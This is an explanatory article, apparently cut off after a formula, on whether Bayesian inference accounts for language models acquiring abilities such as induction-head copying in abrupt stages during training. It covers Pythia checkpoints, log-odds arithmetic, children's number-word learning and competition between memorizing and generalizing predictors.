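# Can Bayesian inference explain why language models acquire capabilities in stages?

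## What staged acquisition is and what a Bayesian explanation claims

Staged acquisition is a pattern in language model training in which an ability stays absent for a long stretch and then appears within a short one. For example, a model may show almost no ability to copy a repeated phrase after training on a billion words or word-pieces of text, but copy it very well after two billion. Several research groups explain such changes with Bayesian inference, the mathematics of revising probabilities as evidence comes in. On their account, training initially favours simple hypotheses about what generates the data, and switches to a more complex hypothesis once enough data support it. Rival accounts attribute the timing to how the training algorithm moves through the space of possible models. Judging between these accounts is difficult partly because the word "Bayesian" covers at least three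 different claims.

### Training, loss and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its predictions depend on its weights, millions or billions of adjustable numbers that start at random values. In each step of training, the algorithm runs the model on a batch of text, compares the predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable.

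The penalty for a single prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that followed, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The loss is the average of these penalties. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the total penalty over a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole text. This identity connects training to Bayes' rule.

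Researchers study a training run through checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at particular steps. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released a public set of checkpoints for models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same English text in the same order. Each step uses 2,097,152 tokens, and a full run covers about 300 billion. Each model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step. There are none between steps 512 and 1,000, where they would have been useful.

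Two runs with identical settings still differ, because the starting weights and the order of the training text are random. The seed is the number that fixes those random choices. To measure its effect, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine further runs at each of five model sizes between 14 million and 410 million weights, for a total of ten seeds per size. Average accuracy on standard tests varied little between seeds. Only two of the fifty runs stood out, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in their loss. Individual answers were less stable. By the end of training, two runs of the same size with different seeds agreed only moderately on which option to pick in a multiple-choice question. So a curve of average performance can reflect the training set-up even where the particular answers depend on the seed.

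A stage is a period of training in which the model's behaviour stays close to one way of predicting, and it ends with a change that is fast relative to the length of that period. Stages are hard to see in the loss curve. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that many abilities could each arrive abruptly but at different times, and the total loss would still fall smoothly. Seeing a stage therefore requires measuring a single ability at every checkpoint.

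### The induction head

The best-studied case is the ability to continue a repeated pattern. Given the sequence A B C A B, a reader expects C. Most language models are transformers, which consist of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Two heads in different layers can together continue the pattern. The head in the earlier layer, called the copy head, records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of C holds a record of B. At the final B, the head in the later layer attends to the position whose record matches B and raises the probability of the token there, which is C. The pair is called an induction head, though strictly the name belongs to the later head.

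One ordinary layer cannot do this, because an attention head computes its scores from the current token and the candidate token, and without the copy head's record the candidate contains no information about the token before it.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared next to each other in the training text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) therefore defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help. When a token recurs, the head must attend to the token that followed it earlier and raise the probability of that token coming next.

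They were also the first to observe that these heads form abruptly. In 34 transformers, they tracked in-context learning, which is the improvement in predictions that comes from earlier text in the prompt with no change to the weights. They measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. Early in training the difference was under 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens it rose to about 0.4, and it stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve showed a small bump. The change also made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the last token of a repeated "The Dursleys" became much easier to predict, but the first "Mrs Potter" became harder, because "Mrs" had twice come before "Dursley". This is what one would expect if prediction had come to rely partly on copying.

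The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is stronger for small models than for large ones. When Olsson and colleagues removed the heads from small trained models, in-context learning fell sharply. They also changed the architecture so that a single layer could match on the preceding token, and one-layer models then acquired an ability they otherwise never develop. For large models with the full set of components, the evidence is mostly correlational.

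Pythia's public checkpoints show how steep the change is. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested five of the models, with 70 million to 410 million weights, on repeated random sequences. The copying advantage is the drop in loss when a sequence repeats, and the induction score measures how strongly, from 0 to 1, the best attention head attends to the right earlier token. Between consecutive checkpoints at 1.07 billion tokens (step 512) and 2.10 billion tokens, the advantage rises from 0.022 to 9.7 nats and the score from 0.019 to 0.93. An advantage of 0.022 nats makes the correct token about 2 per cent more likely, while 9.7 nats makes it about 16,000 times more likely.

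Howe is the sole author, but the checkpoints are public and anyone can repeat the measurement. A more serious limit is that the checkpoints are too far apart to show how quickly the jump happened. It occurred somewhere within 488 steps and could have taken all of them or a few dozen. The copy head had already begun to form by the earlier checkpoint. Researchers dispute whether some other reported jumps are artefacts of the measure, though both measures used here are continuous.

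### Bayes' rule and the claims that borrow its name

Bayesian inference starts from a set of hypotheses. The prior is the probability that each hypothesis has before the data are in. The likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data that actually turned up. Multiplying the two and rescaling, so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior:

P(h | data) = P(data | h) P(h) / Σ P(data | h′) P(h′),

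where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′.

Suppose someone draws balls, with replacement, from one of two urns. One urn holds 80 per cent red balls and the other 20 per cent, and the mostly red urn has a prior probability of 0.1. The first two balls are red. The likelihoods are 0.8² = 0.64 for the mostly red urn and 0.2² = 0.04 for the other. Multiplied by the priors, they give 0.064 and 0.036, so the posterior for the mostly red urn is 0.64. That urn is now the more probable one after two red balls, and with a prior of 0.01 it would have needed more of them.

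Bayes' rule moves probability among hypotheses that already exist. Writing about human causal learning, Wu (2026) argues in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that a change in a learner's confidence in an idea does not explain how the learner came to have that idea. A Bayesian explanation of language models likewise has to state what the hypotheses are, where their prior comes from and what counts as data. Claims described as "Bayesian" differ on these points.

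**A trained model infers the source of its prompt.** The weights are fixed, the data are the tokens in the prompt, and the hypotheses are the prompt's possible sources. A model trained on draws from the two urns would infer from a list of draws which urn they probably came from, and predict the next ball accordingly. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that a model prompted with worked examples infers a latent concept that the examples share. They built a small synthetic dataset on which both transformers and an older kind of network learned from examples in the prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the idea to large models and contrasts learning from a prompt with learning by adjusting weights. This kind of explanation describes what a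 trained model does, so it could be accurate and still leave open whether the model acquired the ability gradually or suddenly.

**Training weighs whole prediction strategies.** Here the data are the training data, and each hypothesis is a predictor, a complete rule for turning a context into a prediction. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) consider two predictors in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. The memorizing predictor assumes that every sequence comes from one of the tasks in the training mixture. The generalizing predictor assumes that tasks come from the wider distribution behind that mixture. In the two-urn example, after ten red balls in a row, the memorizing predictor gives another red ball a probability of 0.80. This is its maximum, because no urn in training was more than 80% red. A generalizing predictor that began by treating every proportion of red balls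 as equally likely gives 11/12, or about 0.92.

Each of these rules applies Bayesian inference to the prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues add a higher level of inference, at which training shifts posterior probability from one rule to the other. The model's output is the average of the two rules' predictions, weighted by that posterior. Most earlier accounts had the model implement a single predictor throughout, so they could not describe a switch between predictors. With two predictors, a stage ends when the posterior shifts quickly from one to the other.

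**Training samples weights from a posterior.** In this version every possible setting of the weights, w, is a hypothesis. Because total loss is a negative log-likelihood, Bayes' rule takes the form

p(w | data) ∝ p(w) exp(−N L(w)),

with N the amount of training data and L(w) the average loss on it. Many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, so the probability of a behaviour is the total over all the settings that produce it. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, carry out this kind of sum for a one-layer network that learns the copy head's task. They average over the weights and obtain a posterior over attention patterns, whose peak is the pattern that prior and data together favour most.

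They separate that peak from the question of whether an optimizer reaches it. This matters because the Bayesian explanation requires both that the posterior change abruptly as data accumulate and that training end up roughly where a random draw from the posterior would. Proving the first does not show whether the second is true.

The strategy account and the weight account both concern when a model acquires a behavior, but one can be true without the other. Wurgaft and colleagues predict a model's outputs without examining its internals, so their scheme could fit well even if the weights of real models looked nothing like draws from a posterior.

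### Three horizontal axes

Plots of "emergence" show some measure of ability rising suddenly in the middle, but researchers put three different quantities on the horizontal axis.

On a plot of steps within one run, every point is the same model, and its weights at each point develop from the earlier ones. The Pythia jump appears on this kind of plot. On a plot of dataset size, each point is a separate model, trained on a fixed dataset until the loss stopped improving. The theory of Lavie and colleagues concerns this kind of plot, with a sharp drop in loss at around 300 training sequences for the standard form of attention. On a plot of model size, each point is a separate model, larger than the last. In experiments on synthetic data by Xie and colleagues, larger models learned better from prompts even when their training loss was the same.

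An ability can rise steeply over training steps yet vary little with model size. Induction, for example, appears suddenly within a run, but the in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues ended near 0.4 nats at many model sizes, except in one-layer models, and Howe's five Pythia models all jumped between the same two checkpoints. Other abilities depend on both model size and training time. Biderman and colleagues tested whether models do better on questions whose key terms are common in the training text. This correlation appeared after 65,000 steps in models with at least 2.8 billion weights, while smaller models largely lacked it throughout training.

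Training steps and dataset size are the easiest to confuse. The standard Pythia runs use about 300 billion tokens of a 334-billion-token corpus, so they never finish a first pass, and every step adds new data. The same is true of the experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, which generate new sequences at every step. Applying a theory of dataset size directly to training steps still assumes that the model at step 1,000 has already learned what a learner with unlimited time would learn from the first 1,000 batches. But the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, affects what the model has learned by then, and Bayes' rule has no term for it. Applying the theory to model size requires a further assumption about how the prior changes as the network grows.

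When a model gains an ability late and quickly within a single training run, the evidence has to settle whether the prior and the accumulated data determine the timing, so that someone who knew both could have predicted it. The timing might instead depend on the path the training algorithm takes, in which case Bayes' rule only supplies a curve that fits afterwards. The answer may differ between a toy task with two known predictors and natural text, where nobody can list all the hypotheses.

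## How Bayesian updating produces steps

A learner that follows Bayes' rule exactly can make one kind of prediction for a long time and then switch to another over a short stretch of data, even when evidence arrives at a steady rate. This happens because evidence adds to the log odds, and over most of the log-odds scale the probability is so close to 0 or 1 that changes in it have no visible effect.

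### Two hypotheses

Consider two predictors with fixed rules. The simple predictor lacks some skill, such as copying a repeated phrase. The skilled predictor has it and otherwise makes the same predictions. Dividing Bayes' rule for one by Bayes' rule for the other removes the sum over all hypotheses, which both share. The posterior odds then equal the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. The log likelihood of N tokens is minus N times the average loss, so taking logarithms gives

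log posterior odds = gN − c.

The loss gap g is how much lower the skilled predictor's average loss is, in nats per token. The complexity penalty c is the logarithm of the simple predictor's prior probability divided by the skilled predictor's. The log odds of the skilled predictor start at −c and rise linearly with the number of tokens N, so the two predictors are equally probable at N = c/g. The skilled predictor's posterior probability is 1/(1 + exp(c − gN)), an S-shaped curve.

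Suppose the skill matters on 1 per cent of tokens and saves 1 nat on each, so that g is 0.01, and suppose c is 500 nats. (Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of description, 500 nats corresponds to about 720 extra bits, or 90 bytes.) The odds are even at 50,000 tokens. At 40,000 tokens the data favour the skill by 400 nats, but the posterior probability of the skilled predictor is only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. That probability reaches 1 per cent about 460 tokens before the odds are even and 99 per cent about 460 tokens after. The change from 1 to 99 per cent therefore takes about 920 tokens, less than 2 per cent of the tokens seen by then, and only about nine of those 920 involve the skill.

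Raising the posterior probability of a skill from 1 to 99 per cent always takes 9.2 nats of evidence. If it takes c nats to overcome the prior odds against the skill, the switch lasts 9.2/c of the waiting time, however common the skill is. A skill that matters on 0.1 per cent of tokens, with the same c and the same evidence per use, reaches even odds at 500,000 tokens, and its switch takes 9,200 tokens. When c is small, there is no step. In the two-urn example, the prior odds of nine to one against the mostly red urn amount to only 2.2 nats, so the posterior moves noticeably with the first ball.

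These figures are averages. The number of relevant tokens varies by chance between texts, and the crossing point in the example has a standard deviation of about 2,200 tokens. That is more than the width of the switch, so a curve averaged over many training sets would rise more gradually than the curve for any single set.

The same arithmetic applies to real text. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) compares two predictors on *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One guesses each character from the character before it, and the other from the two characters before it. Both learn their letter statistics as they read, and the two-character predictor has far more to learn, so it falls about 40,000 bits behind over the first 100,000 characters. After that it predicts better, but it doesn't catch up until about character 310,000. Until then, a Bayesian average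 of the two behaves like the one-character predictor. The two-character predictor catches up at an average of 0.19 bits per character, and at that rate its posterior probability would go from 1 to 99 per cent in about 70 characters.

The two-character predictor started without a large penalty and accumulated extra loss while learning its statistics, so c in the formula need not be an explicit preference for simplicity. The delay can add only a limited amount of loss. As van Erven and colleagues point out, the total loss of a Bayesian average never exceeds that of the best hypothesis by more than the negative logarithm of that hypothesis's prior probability. In the 50,000-token example, this limit is about 500 nats.

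### More than two hypotheses

With three or more hypotheses, the score of each is still a straight line when plotted against N. It starts at minus the hypothesis's complexity penalty and falls by its average loss for each token. The hypothesis with the highest line is the most probable. As N grows, hypotheses with lower loss and larger penalties become the most probable in turn, so the learner's loss falls in steps. If the common skill and the rare skill above each add 500 nats to the penalty, the learner has neither skill until 50,000 tokens, only the common one until 500,000, and both after that.

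Some hypotheses never take the lead. If a partial version of the common skill carries a penalty of 400 nats and saves 0.005 nats per token, it would overtake the simple predictor at 80,000 tokens, but the full skill has already done so at 50,000. An intermediate stage appears only if the ratio of added penalty to added saving per token is lower for the step to that stage than for the step beyond it.

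Skills can also share parts, which makes the complexity penalty for having both smaller than the sum of their separate penalties. If learning the common skill first reduces the rare skill's additional penalty from 500 to 200 nats, the model acquires the rare skill after 200,000 tokens instead of 500,000. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) surveys other explanations for dependence between skills, in which imbalance between tasks produces "domino" effects or broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

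### Why the total loss can look smooth

In the example, the loss on tokens that need the skill drops by 1 nat, while the average loss over all tokens drops by 0.01 nats. If the average loss is 3 nats, that is a drop of about 0.3%, which is too small to see on the loss curve.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked out what thousands of such drops add up to. They treat a network's knowledge as a set of discrete skills, which it learns in order of how often each is needed to predict the training data. If the frequencies of the skills follow a power law, the total loss follows one too. The log-odds formula gives the same order when every skill has the same initial penalty and reduces the loss by the same amount per use. Suppose the first skill matters on 1 per cent of tokens, the second on a quarter of that, the third on a ninth, and so on. If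 each skill has a penalty of 500 nats and saves 1 nat per use, the model learns the first three after 50,000, 200,000 and 450,000 tokens, and the tenth after 5 million. A hundred times more data yields ten times as many skills and leaves roughly a tenth as much reducible loss. On logarithmic axes, the reducible loss falls in nearly a straight line, although the model learns each skill in a step. Michaud and colleagues tentatively found that skill frequencies in real language models roughly follow the power law their theory needs.

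Two studies looked for the hidden steps more directly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, grouped examples whose losses changed together during training. In both synthetic arithmetic and English text, some groups showed interpretable breakthroughs that were not visible in the total loss. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) studies BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words. When training suppressed attention to grammatical structure, the model improved at using one length of context after another, starting with the longest, while its loss on unseen text fell smoothly. A smooth total loss is therefore not evidence for or against steps, since gradual learning of every skill would also produce one.

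### What the mechanism predicts

If training works this way, measurements of individual skills should show four things:

- Between switches, the model's predictions match those of a simpler predictor, and its loss on the relevant tokens stays at that predictor's level. Anyone who can write the simpler predictor down can calculate the level in advance.
- Skills arrive in order of their extra complexity cost divided by their extra saving per token. An expensive skill can therefore come early if the data call for it often enough.
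- Switches are short compared with the plateaus before them, and a higher complexity cost makes them relatively shorter.
- Skills that depend on rarer data arrive later. With cost and saving per use held fixed, halving the frequency doubles the wait.

Almost any theory of learning predicts that rarer things take longer to learn, so only the proportion in the last prediction is informative. The level of the plateau is a more demanding test because it covers everything the model outputs during a stage, not just the time at which the stage ends.

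### What Bayes' rule leaves open

Bayes' rule does not supply the list of hypotheses, the prior, or the rate of exchange between training tokens and independent pieces of evidence. Changing these one at a time has the following effects on the example:

| Change | Odds are even at (tokens) | Going from 1% to 99% takes (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 920 |
| The skill is ten times rarer | 500,000 | 9,200 |
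| The complexity cost is 5,000 nats | 500,000 | 920 |
| Each token counts as a tenth of an observation | 500,000 | 9,200 |
| The skill consists of 100 separate parts | 50,000 for each part | 92,000 |

Whether there is a step depends on the list of hypotheses. Suppose the learner can acquire the skill in 100 independent parts, each of which carries a prior penalty of 5 nats and reduces the loss by 0.0001 nats per token. The total penalty and the total reduction in loss are the same as before, but the probability of each part rises from under 1 per cent at the start to 99 per cent at about 96,000 tokens, so the skill improves gradually. The original example produced a sharp step because it treated the skill as all or nothing. A Bayesian explanation of an abrupt change therefore needs a reason why the learner has no partial versions of the skill with small penalties.

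The prior affects when a switch happens. A tenfold increase in the complexity penalty delays it as much as a tenfold drop in frequency, so we can't tell from the timing of a single switch which one caused the delay. How long the switch takes could distinguish them, but only if the checkpoints are closely spaced. An independent measure of complexity would also help, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives one from the geometry of the weights.

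When a Bayesian learner switches predictors also depends on what its prior ranges over. On *Dorian Gray*, van Erven and colleagues tried a prior over sequences of predictors, which allows one predictor to be best early and another later. The resulting learner switched to the two-character predictor at around 100,000 characters instead of 310,000, almost as soon as that predictor became the better one. Both learners are Bayesian and used the same two predictors on the same book, so the claim that a model switched when a Bayesian would is not definite until someone specifies the prior.

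Bayes' rule uses all the evidence in each token, but a network in training may extract less. If it extracts a tenth as much, the switch comes after ten times as many tokens and takes ten times as many to complete, exactly as it would for a rarer skill. Wurgaft and colleagues account for this with a fitted discount that makes the effective evidence grow more slowly than N.

Repeated data raise a similar problem. Suppose the corpus has only 40,000 tokens and the model reads it several times. If repeats count as much as new data, the crossing comes a quarter of the way through the second pass. If they don't count at all, the log odds stop at −100 and the model never acquires the skill. In its derivation of how loss depends on data, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) assumes that repeated passes over a corpus create no new rare skills.

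### A precedent: how children learn number words

Cognitive scientists had already used this mechanism to explain stages in children's learning. *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012), the best-known example, models how children learn what number words mean. Noah Goodman is also one of Wurgaft's co-authors.

At around age two, children can recite "one, two, three" without knowing what the words mean. *Introducing Mr. Three* describes how they then learn the meanings in stages, with long delays in between. A "one-knower" hands over one object when asked for one, but cannot reliably produce two or three. The child later becomes a two-knower, a three-knower and sometimes a four-knower. At about three and a half, children seem to work out the remaining words all at once, because they have grasped that counting gives the size of a set.

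In the model, each hypothesis is a small program that takes a set of objects and returns a number word or "undefined". The building blocks include tests for whether a set has exactly one, two or three members, operations on sets, logical operations, and a step to the next word in the counting list. A program can also call itself (recursion). The two-knower program returns "one" for one object, "two" for two and "undefined" for anything else. The counting program returns "one" for a single object. For a larger set, it removes an object, runs itself on the rest, and returns the word after the result. There are infinitely many possible programs, including many odd ones, such as a program that starts again at "one" after "five".

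The prior favours short programs that reuse their parts, and it adds a penalty for recursion, about 25 nats in the main simulation. The likelihood allows for noise. With ten number words and the main noise setting, a program that gives the right word for a set assigns that word a probability of 0.775. A program that returns "undefined" assigns it 0.1, and one that gives a wrong word assigns it 0.025. Because a wrong word gets a lower likelihood than "undefined", the model leaves the higher words undefined, much as children do.

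Piantadosi and colleagues then calculated the posterior for different amounts of simulated data, with word frequencies taken from transcripts of speech around young children. As the data increased, the most probable behaviour went from one-knower to two-knower to three-knower and then to full counting. After 200 observations, the leading counting program had a posterior probability of about 0.39, while a typical three-knower program had a probability of about 7 in a million.

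The log-odds formula shows why the last step is so large. *Cognitive Primitives and Bayesian Number Word Learning* (Riley, Savelson and Singh, 2023) reports that "one" makes up 68 per cent of the number words in the same transcripts, "two" 14 per cent and "three" 6 per cent. Adding "three" to a two-knower's program improves the fit by about 0.07 nats per observation. Switching from that program to the counting program improves it by about 0.15 more, because the counting program covers every word from "four" to "ten" at once. At that rate, about 165 observations outweigh the recursion penalty, or somewhat fewer, since the counting program is otherwise shorter than the three-knower program. Learning "four", "five" and "six" separately would lengthen the program each time and improve the fit by less and less.

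The recursion penalty is a free parameter, so the model cannot predict when the final step happens, as Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge. Penalties between about 20 and 65 nats give roughly the right sequence. With no penalty the learner jumps to counting soon after learning "one", and with a penalty of 100 nats it spends a long time as a four-knower. Regardless of tuning, the model predicts that a child who only ever heard the first three number words would never make the final step, because the three-knower program would already explain everything the child had heard.

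The sequence also depends on the building blocks. Riley and colleagues made eleven changes to the building blocks or the word frequencies, and only one, an added test for sets of four, preserved the child-like order. Four of the changed models never learned to count. These results suggest that the hypothesis space strongly affects the order, but the comparison with Piantadosi and colleagues is imperfect. Piantadosi and colleagues varied the amount of data and ran a million steps of random search through the programs each time. Riley and colleagues used 300 observations and 50,000 search steps, and they recorded the search step at which the learner reached counting. Some of their odd sequences may reflect the path of the search rather than the posterior.

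Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2013), in *Can statistical learning bootstrap the integers?*, accept that the model reorganizes its procedures roughly as children do, but dispute that this is "bootstrapping", the construction of a new system of concepts out of an older one. Children's stages are also less distinct than the model's. *Recognition of small numbers in subset knowers* found that children who had not yet mastered counting could, as a group, identify set sizes beyond their supposed level more often than chance, although one-knowers seemed to struggle with three and four. A program that returns "undefined" has no such partial knowledge. Ramscar, Dye and colleagues (2011), in *The Enigma of Number*, had already proposed that a continuous learning system, without discrete programs, produces apparent discontinuities because of how number words and set sizes occur in the child's environment.

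## Competition between prediction strategies during training

Piantadosi and colleagues had to guess which programs a child might consider. Researchers who train small transformers on artificial tasks have an easier job because they know exactly how the data are generated. They can calculate what an ideal learner would predict and compare this with the network's outputs at every checkpoint. Early studies examined how a trained model responds to a prompt, and later ones examined how its prediction strategy changes during training.

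### Inference inside a prompt

Xie and colleagues considered a language model trained on documents from a mixture of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model produces text from an unseen state that changes at random from one token to the next. Each document has a concept, which sets the probabilities of those changes. In short biographies, for instance, a name tends to lead to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict the rest of a document well, the language model has to infer the concept from the text so far.

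A prompt made of worked examples has a low probability under the training distribution. It might give Einstein's nationality, then Gandhi's, and stop after "Marie Curie was", but real biographies rarely go from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the model can still infer the concept the examples share. In their analysis, n examples multiply the odds of a wrong concept against the right one by exp(nr), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r is −1, five examples cut those odds to less than 1 per cent of their starting value. The proof requires each example to provide more information about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples can obscure. Longer examples therefore help, even when the extra tokens are in the question rather than the answer.

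This is the log-odds formula again, with examples in the prompt in place of training data. It does not include training time because Xie and colleagues assume that the model already matches the training distribution exactly. They also assume that the concept behind the prompt belongs to the family that generated the training documents, so their analysis does not cover tasks from outside the training mixture. What a model does with such a task depends on how many tasks the mixture contains.

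### Two ways to predict the next ball

Suppose the training mixture again consists of the two urns with 20 and 80 per cent red balls, but this time only six of the ten balls drawn are red. For the memorizing predictor, each red ball multiplies the odds of the mostly red urn by four, and each ball of another colour divides them by four, so the odds after ten draws are 16 to 1. It therefore predicts another red ball with probability 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2, or about 0.76. The generalizing predictor, again with a uniform prior over proportions, gives (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.58.

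Over ten draws from one of the two training urns, the memorizing predictor's total penalty is about 0.13 nats lower on average than the generalizing predictor's. The generalizing predictor does better over a long series of draws from a new urn with 60 per cent red balls. Its predicted probability of red converges to 0.60, while the memorizing predictor's settles on 0.80, after which the memorizing predictor's penalty is about 0.10 nats higher per draw on average.

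The difference between the two predictors shrinks as the mixture includes more urns. With ten training urns, evenly spaced from 5 to 95 per cent red, the memorizing and generalizing predictors both give 0.58 after the same ten draws. Memorizing the list of urns gives little advantage when the urns span nearly the whole range of proportions.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) made this comparison on linear regression. Each task is a set of eight hidden numbers. The transformer sees up to 16 examples, each with eight random inputs and a target. The target is the sum of the inputs weighted by the hidden numbers, plus noise. The transformer has to predict each target from its inputs and the earlier examples. The memorizing predictor averages the D sets of hidden numbers from the training mixture,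 weighted by how well each set fits the examples. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which fits the examples while keeping the estimated numbers small.

With up to about 64 tasks (2⁶), the transformer's error matched that of the memorizing predictor, and it did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the memorizing predictor, but its training loss was higher than memorization would have given. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), training on more sequences moved the transformer further from ridge regression, while above the threshold it moved the transformer closer. Doubling the batch size and doubling the number of steps gave the same threshold.

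One possible explanation is that the network memorizes its tasks imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each task in the memorizing predictor with a cloud of similar tasks, and chose the cloud size that gave the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this modified predictor.

The high-diversity behaviour was called non-Bayesian because a Bayesian learner whose prior matches the training mixture would memorize. But a learner whose prior instead favours simple predictors could end up with ridge regression and still follow Bayes' rule.

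### The formula

Wurgaft and colleagues turned this idea into a theory of the whole training run, in which the network's output is always a blend:

prediction = p × (memorizing prediction) + (1 − p) × (generalizing prediction).

In the two-urn example, p = 0.5 would give a probability of about 0.67 for red. The weight p is the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor, which follows from its log posterior odds against the generalizing one:

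log posterior odds = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β.

The loss gap ΔL(D) is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks is than the generalizing predictor's. The complexity penalty ΔK(D)^β is shorthand for ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors in bits. The parameters α, β and γ are adjustable. If α is 0 and β is 1, the formula reduces to the straight line gN − c, where N is the number of training steps, which is proportional to the amount of data because every batch is new.

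Wurgaft and colleagues derive the formula by adding up the posterior probability of all the weight settings that implement a predictor. These settings make the same predictions, so they all assign the same likelihood to the data. The predictor's score therefore combines the likelihood of the data under that predictor with the total prior probability of the weights that implement it. They make one assumption about each of these two quantities.

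Wurgaft and colleagues derive the likelihood's discount on evidence from how loss falls during training. Researchers have often observed that a network's loss approaches its final value as a power law, exceeding it by about A/N^α after N steps. Wurgaft and colleagues add up this excess over the run and divide by the loss that an ideal learner would remove in one step. The result, which they call the effective number of samples, grows as N^(1−α). With α = 0.5, a hundred times as many steps provide only ten times as much evidence.

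A weak point in this argument is that the divisor is each predictor's own average loss, which differs between the two, but the final formula uses a single γ for both. If each predictor kept its own divisor, its loss would cancel out of its score and the loss gap would disappear from the odds. The power of N is therefore better treated as a plausible guess about how evidence accumulates, and its support has to come from the fits.

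They assume that simpler predictors have a higher prior probability, proportional to 2 to the power −K^β. Here K is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that implements the predictor. No method can compute K in general, so they estimated it by compressing the Python code for each predictor, together with any data it needs, with four standard compression programs and taking the smallest result. Unlike the generalizing predictor, the memorizing predictor for urns needs a table of all the training urns, so its program grows with D. The exponent β is supposed to convert the length of a program into a measure of how difficult the predictor is for a transformer to implement.

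The formula explains both patterns seen in earlier experiments. Early in training, the complexity penalty outweighs the loss term, so the network generalizes. The loss term grows with N, and if the memorizing predictor has the lower loss, the network eventually switches to it. The network therefore gets better at new tasks and then loses that ability, which is called transience. More tasks raise the penalty and narrow the loss gap, so after the same number of steps, a network trained with a small D has memorized while one trained with a large D still generalizes.

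### How well it fits

The experiments covered linear regression, the urn task with 8, 12 or 16 colours of ball, and classification. In the classification task, each sequence is a list of noisy items labelled 0 or 1, followed by a noisy version of one of those items without its label. A memorizing predictor stores the labels of all D training items and ignores the list. A generalizing predictor finds the items in the list that resemble the unlabelled one and uses their labels.

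Wurgaft and colleagues trained 11 transformers for each of 72 combinations of network width, sequence length and task dimension. The training mixtures contained between 4 and 4,096 tasks, and most runs lasted 100,000 steps. The checkpoints from each set of 11 runs form a map, with training time on one axis and task diversity on the other. On each map, the researchers fitted the three parameters to 80 per cent of the points and used the other 20 per cent to check the fit. An earlier method by Park and colleagues fits the blending weight separately at every point, which would take more than 900 parameters on many of these maps.

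The theory's predictions were close to the networks' outputs. In regression, the mean R² was 0.97, where 1 would mean the theory accounted for all the variation. In classification, mean agreement was 0.92. In the urn task, the mean rank correlation was 0.97, but rank correlation only measures whether two sets of predictions come in the same order, so it would miss probabilities that are consistently too extreme.

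They also directly measured where each network stood between the two predictors, on a scale from 0 (generalizing) to 1 (memorizing). The fitting procedure did not use these measurements, yet their correlation with the calculated posterior probabilities was 0.98 or 0.99 for all three kinds of task. These correlations are impressive, but the held-out 20 per cent of points came from the same maps as the rest, and with three adjustable parameters it is hard to tell how demanding the test was.

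All three parameters were necessary. Without α, the predicted switch to memorization came much too fast. Without β, the penalty on memorizing was far too severe. A table of 256 urns with eight colours contains 2,048 numbers, or 65,536 bits if each takes 32 bits. Before compression, which shortens the table somewhat, this length would mean a penalty of around 45,000 nats without β, compared with about 177 with β = 0.5.

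The complexity measure failed in the three classification maps with 16-dimensional items. At low task diversity, the two predictors had almost the same loss and their compressed programs were about the same size, so the formula did not strongly favor either, but the transformers clearly memorized. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five in those three maps, and even then the theory gave memorization too little weight at some low diversities. They argue that memorizing a few items must be much simpler for a transformer than copying a label from a matching item, although the two take about the same amount of Python. If so, compressed program length only roughly approximates the prior of a real network, and someone who had to fix the prior before training would have got these cases wrong.

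### When memorization takes over

The predicted time of the switch follows from setting the log posterior odds to zero. The loss term then equals the complexity penalty, and solving for N gives

N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γ ΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α)).

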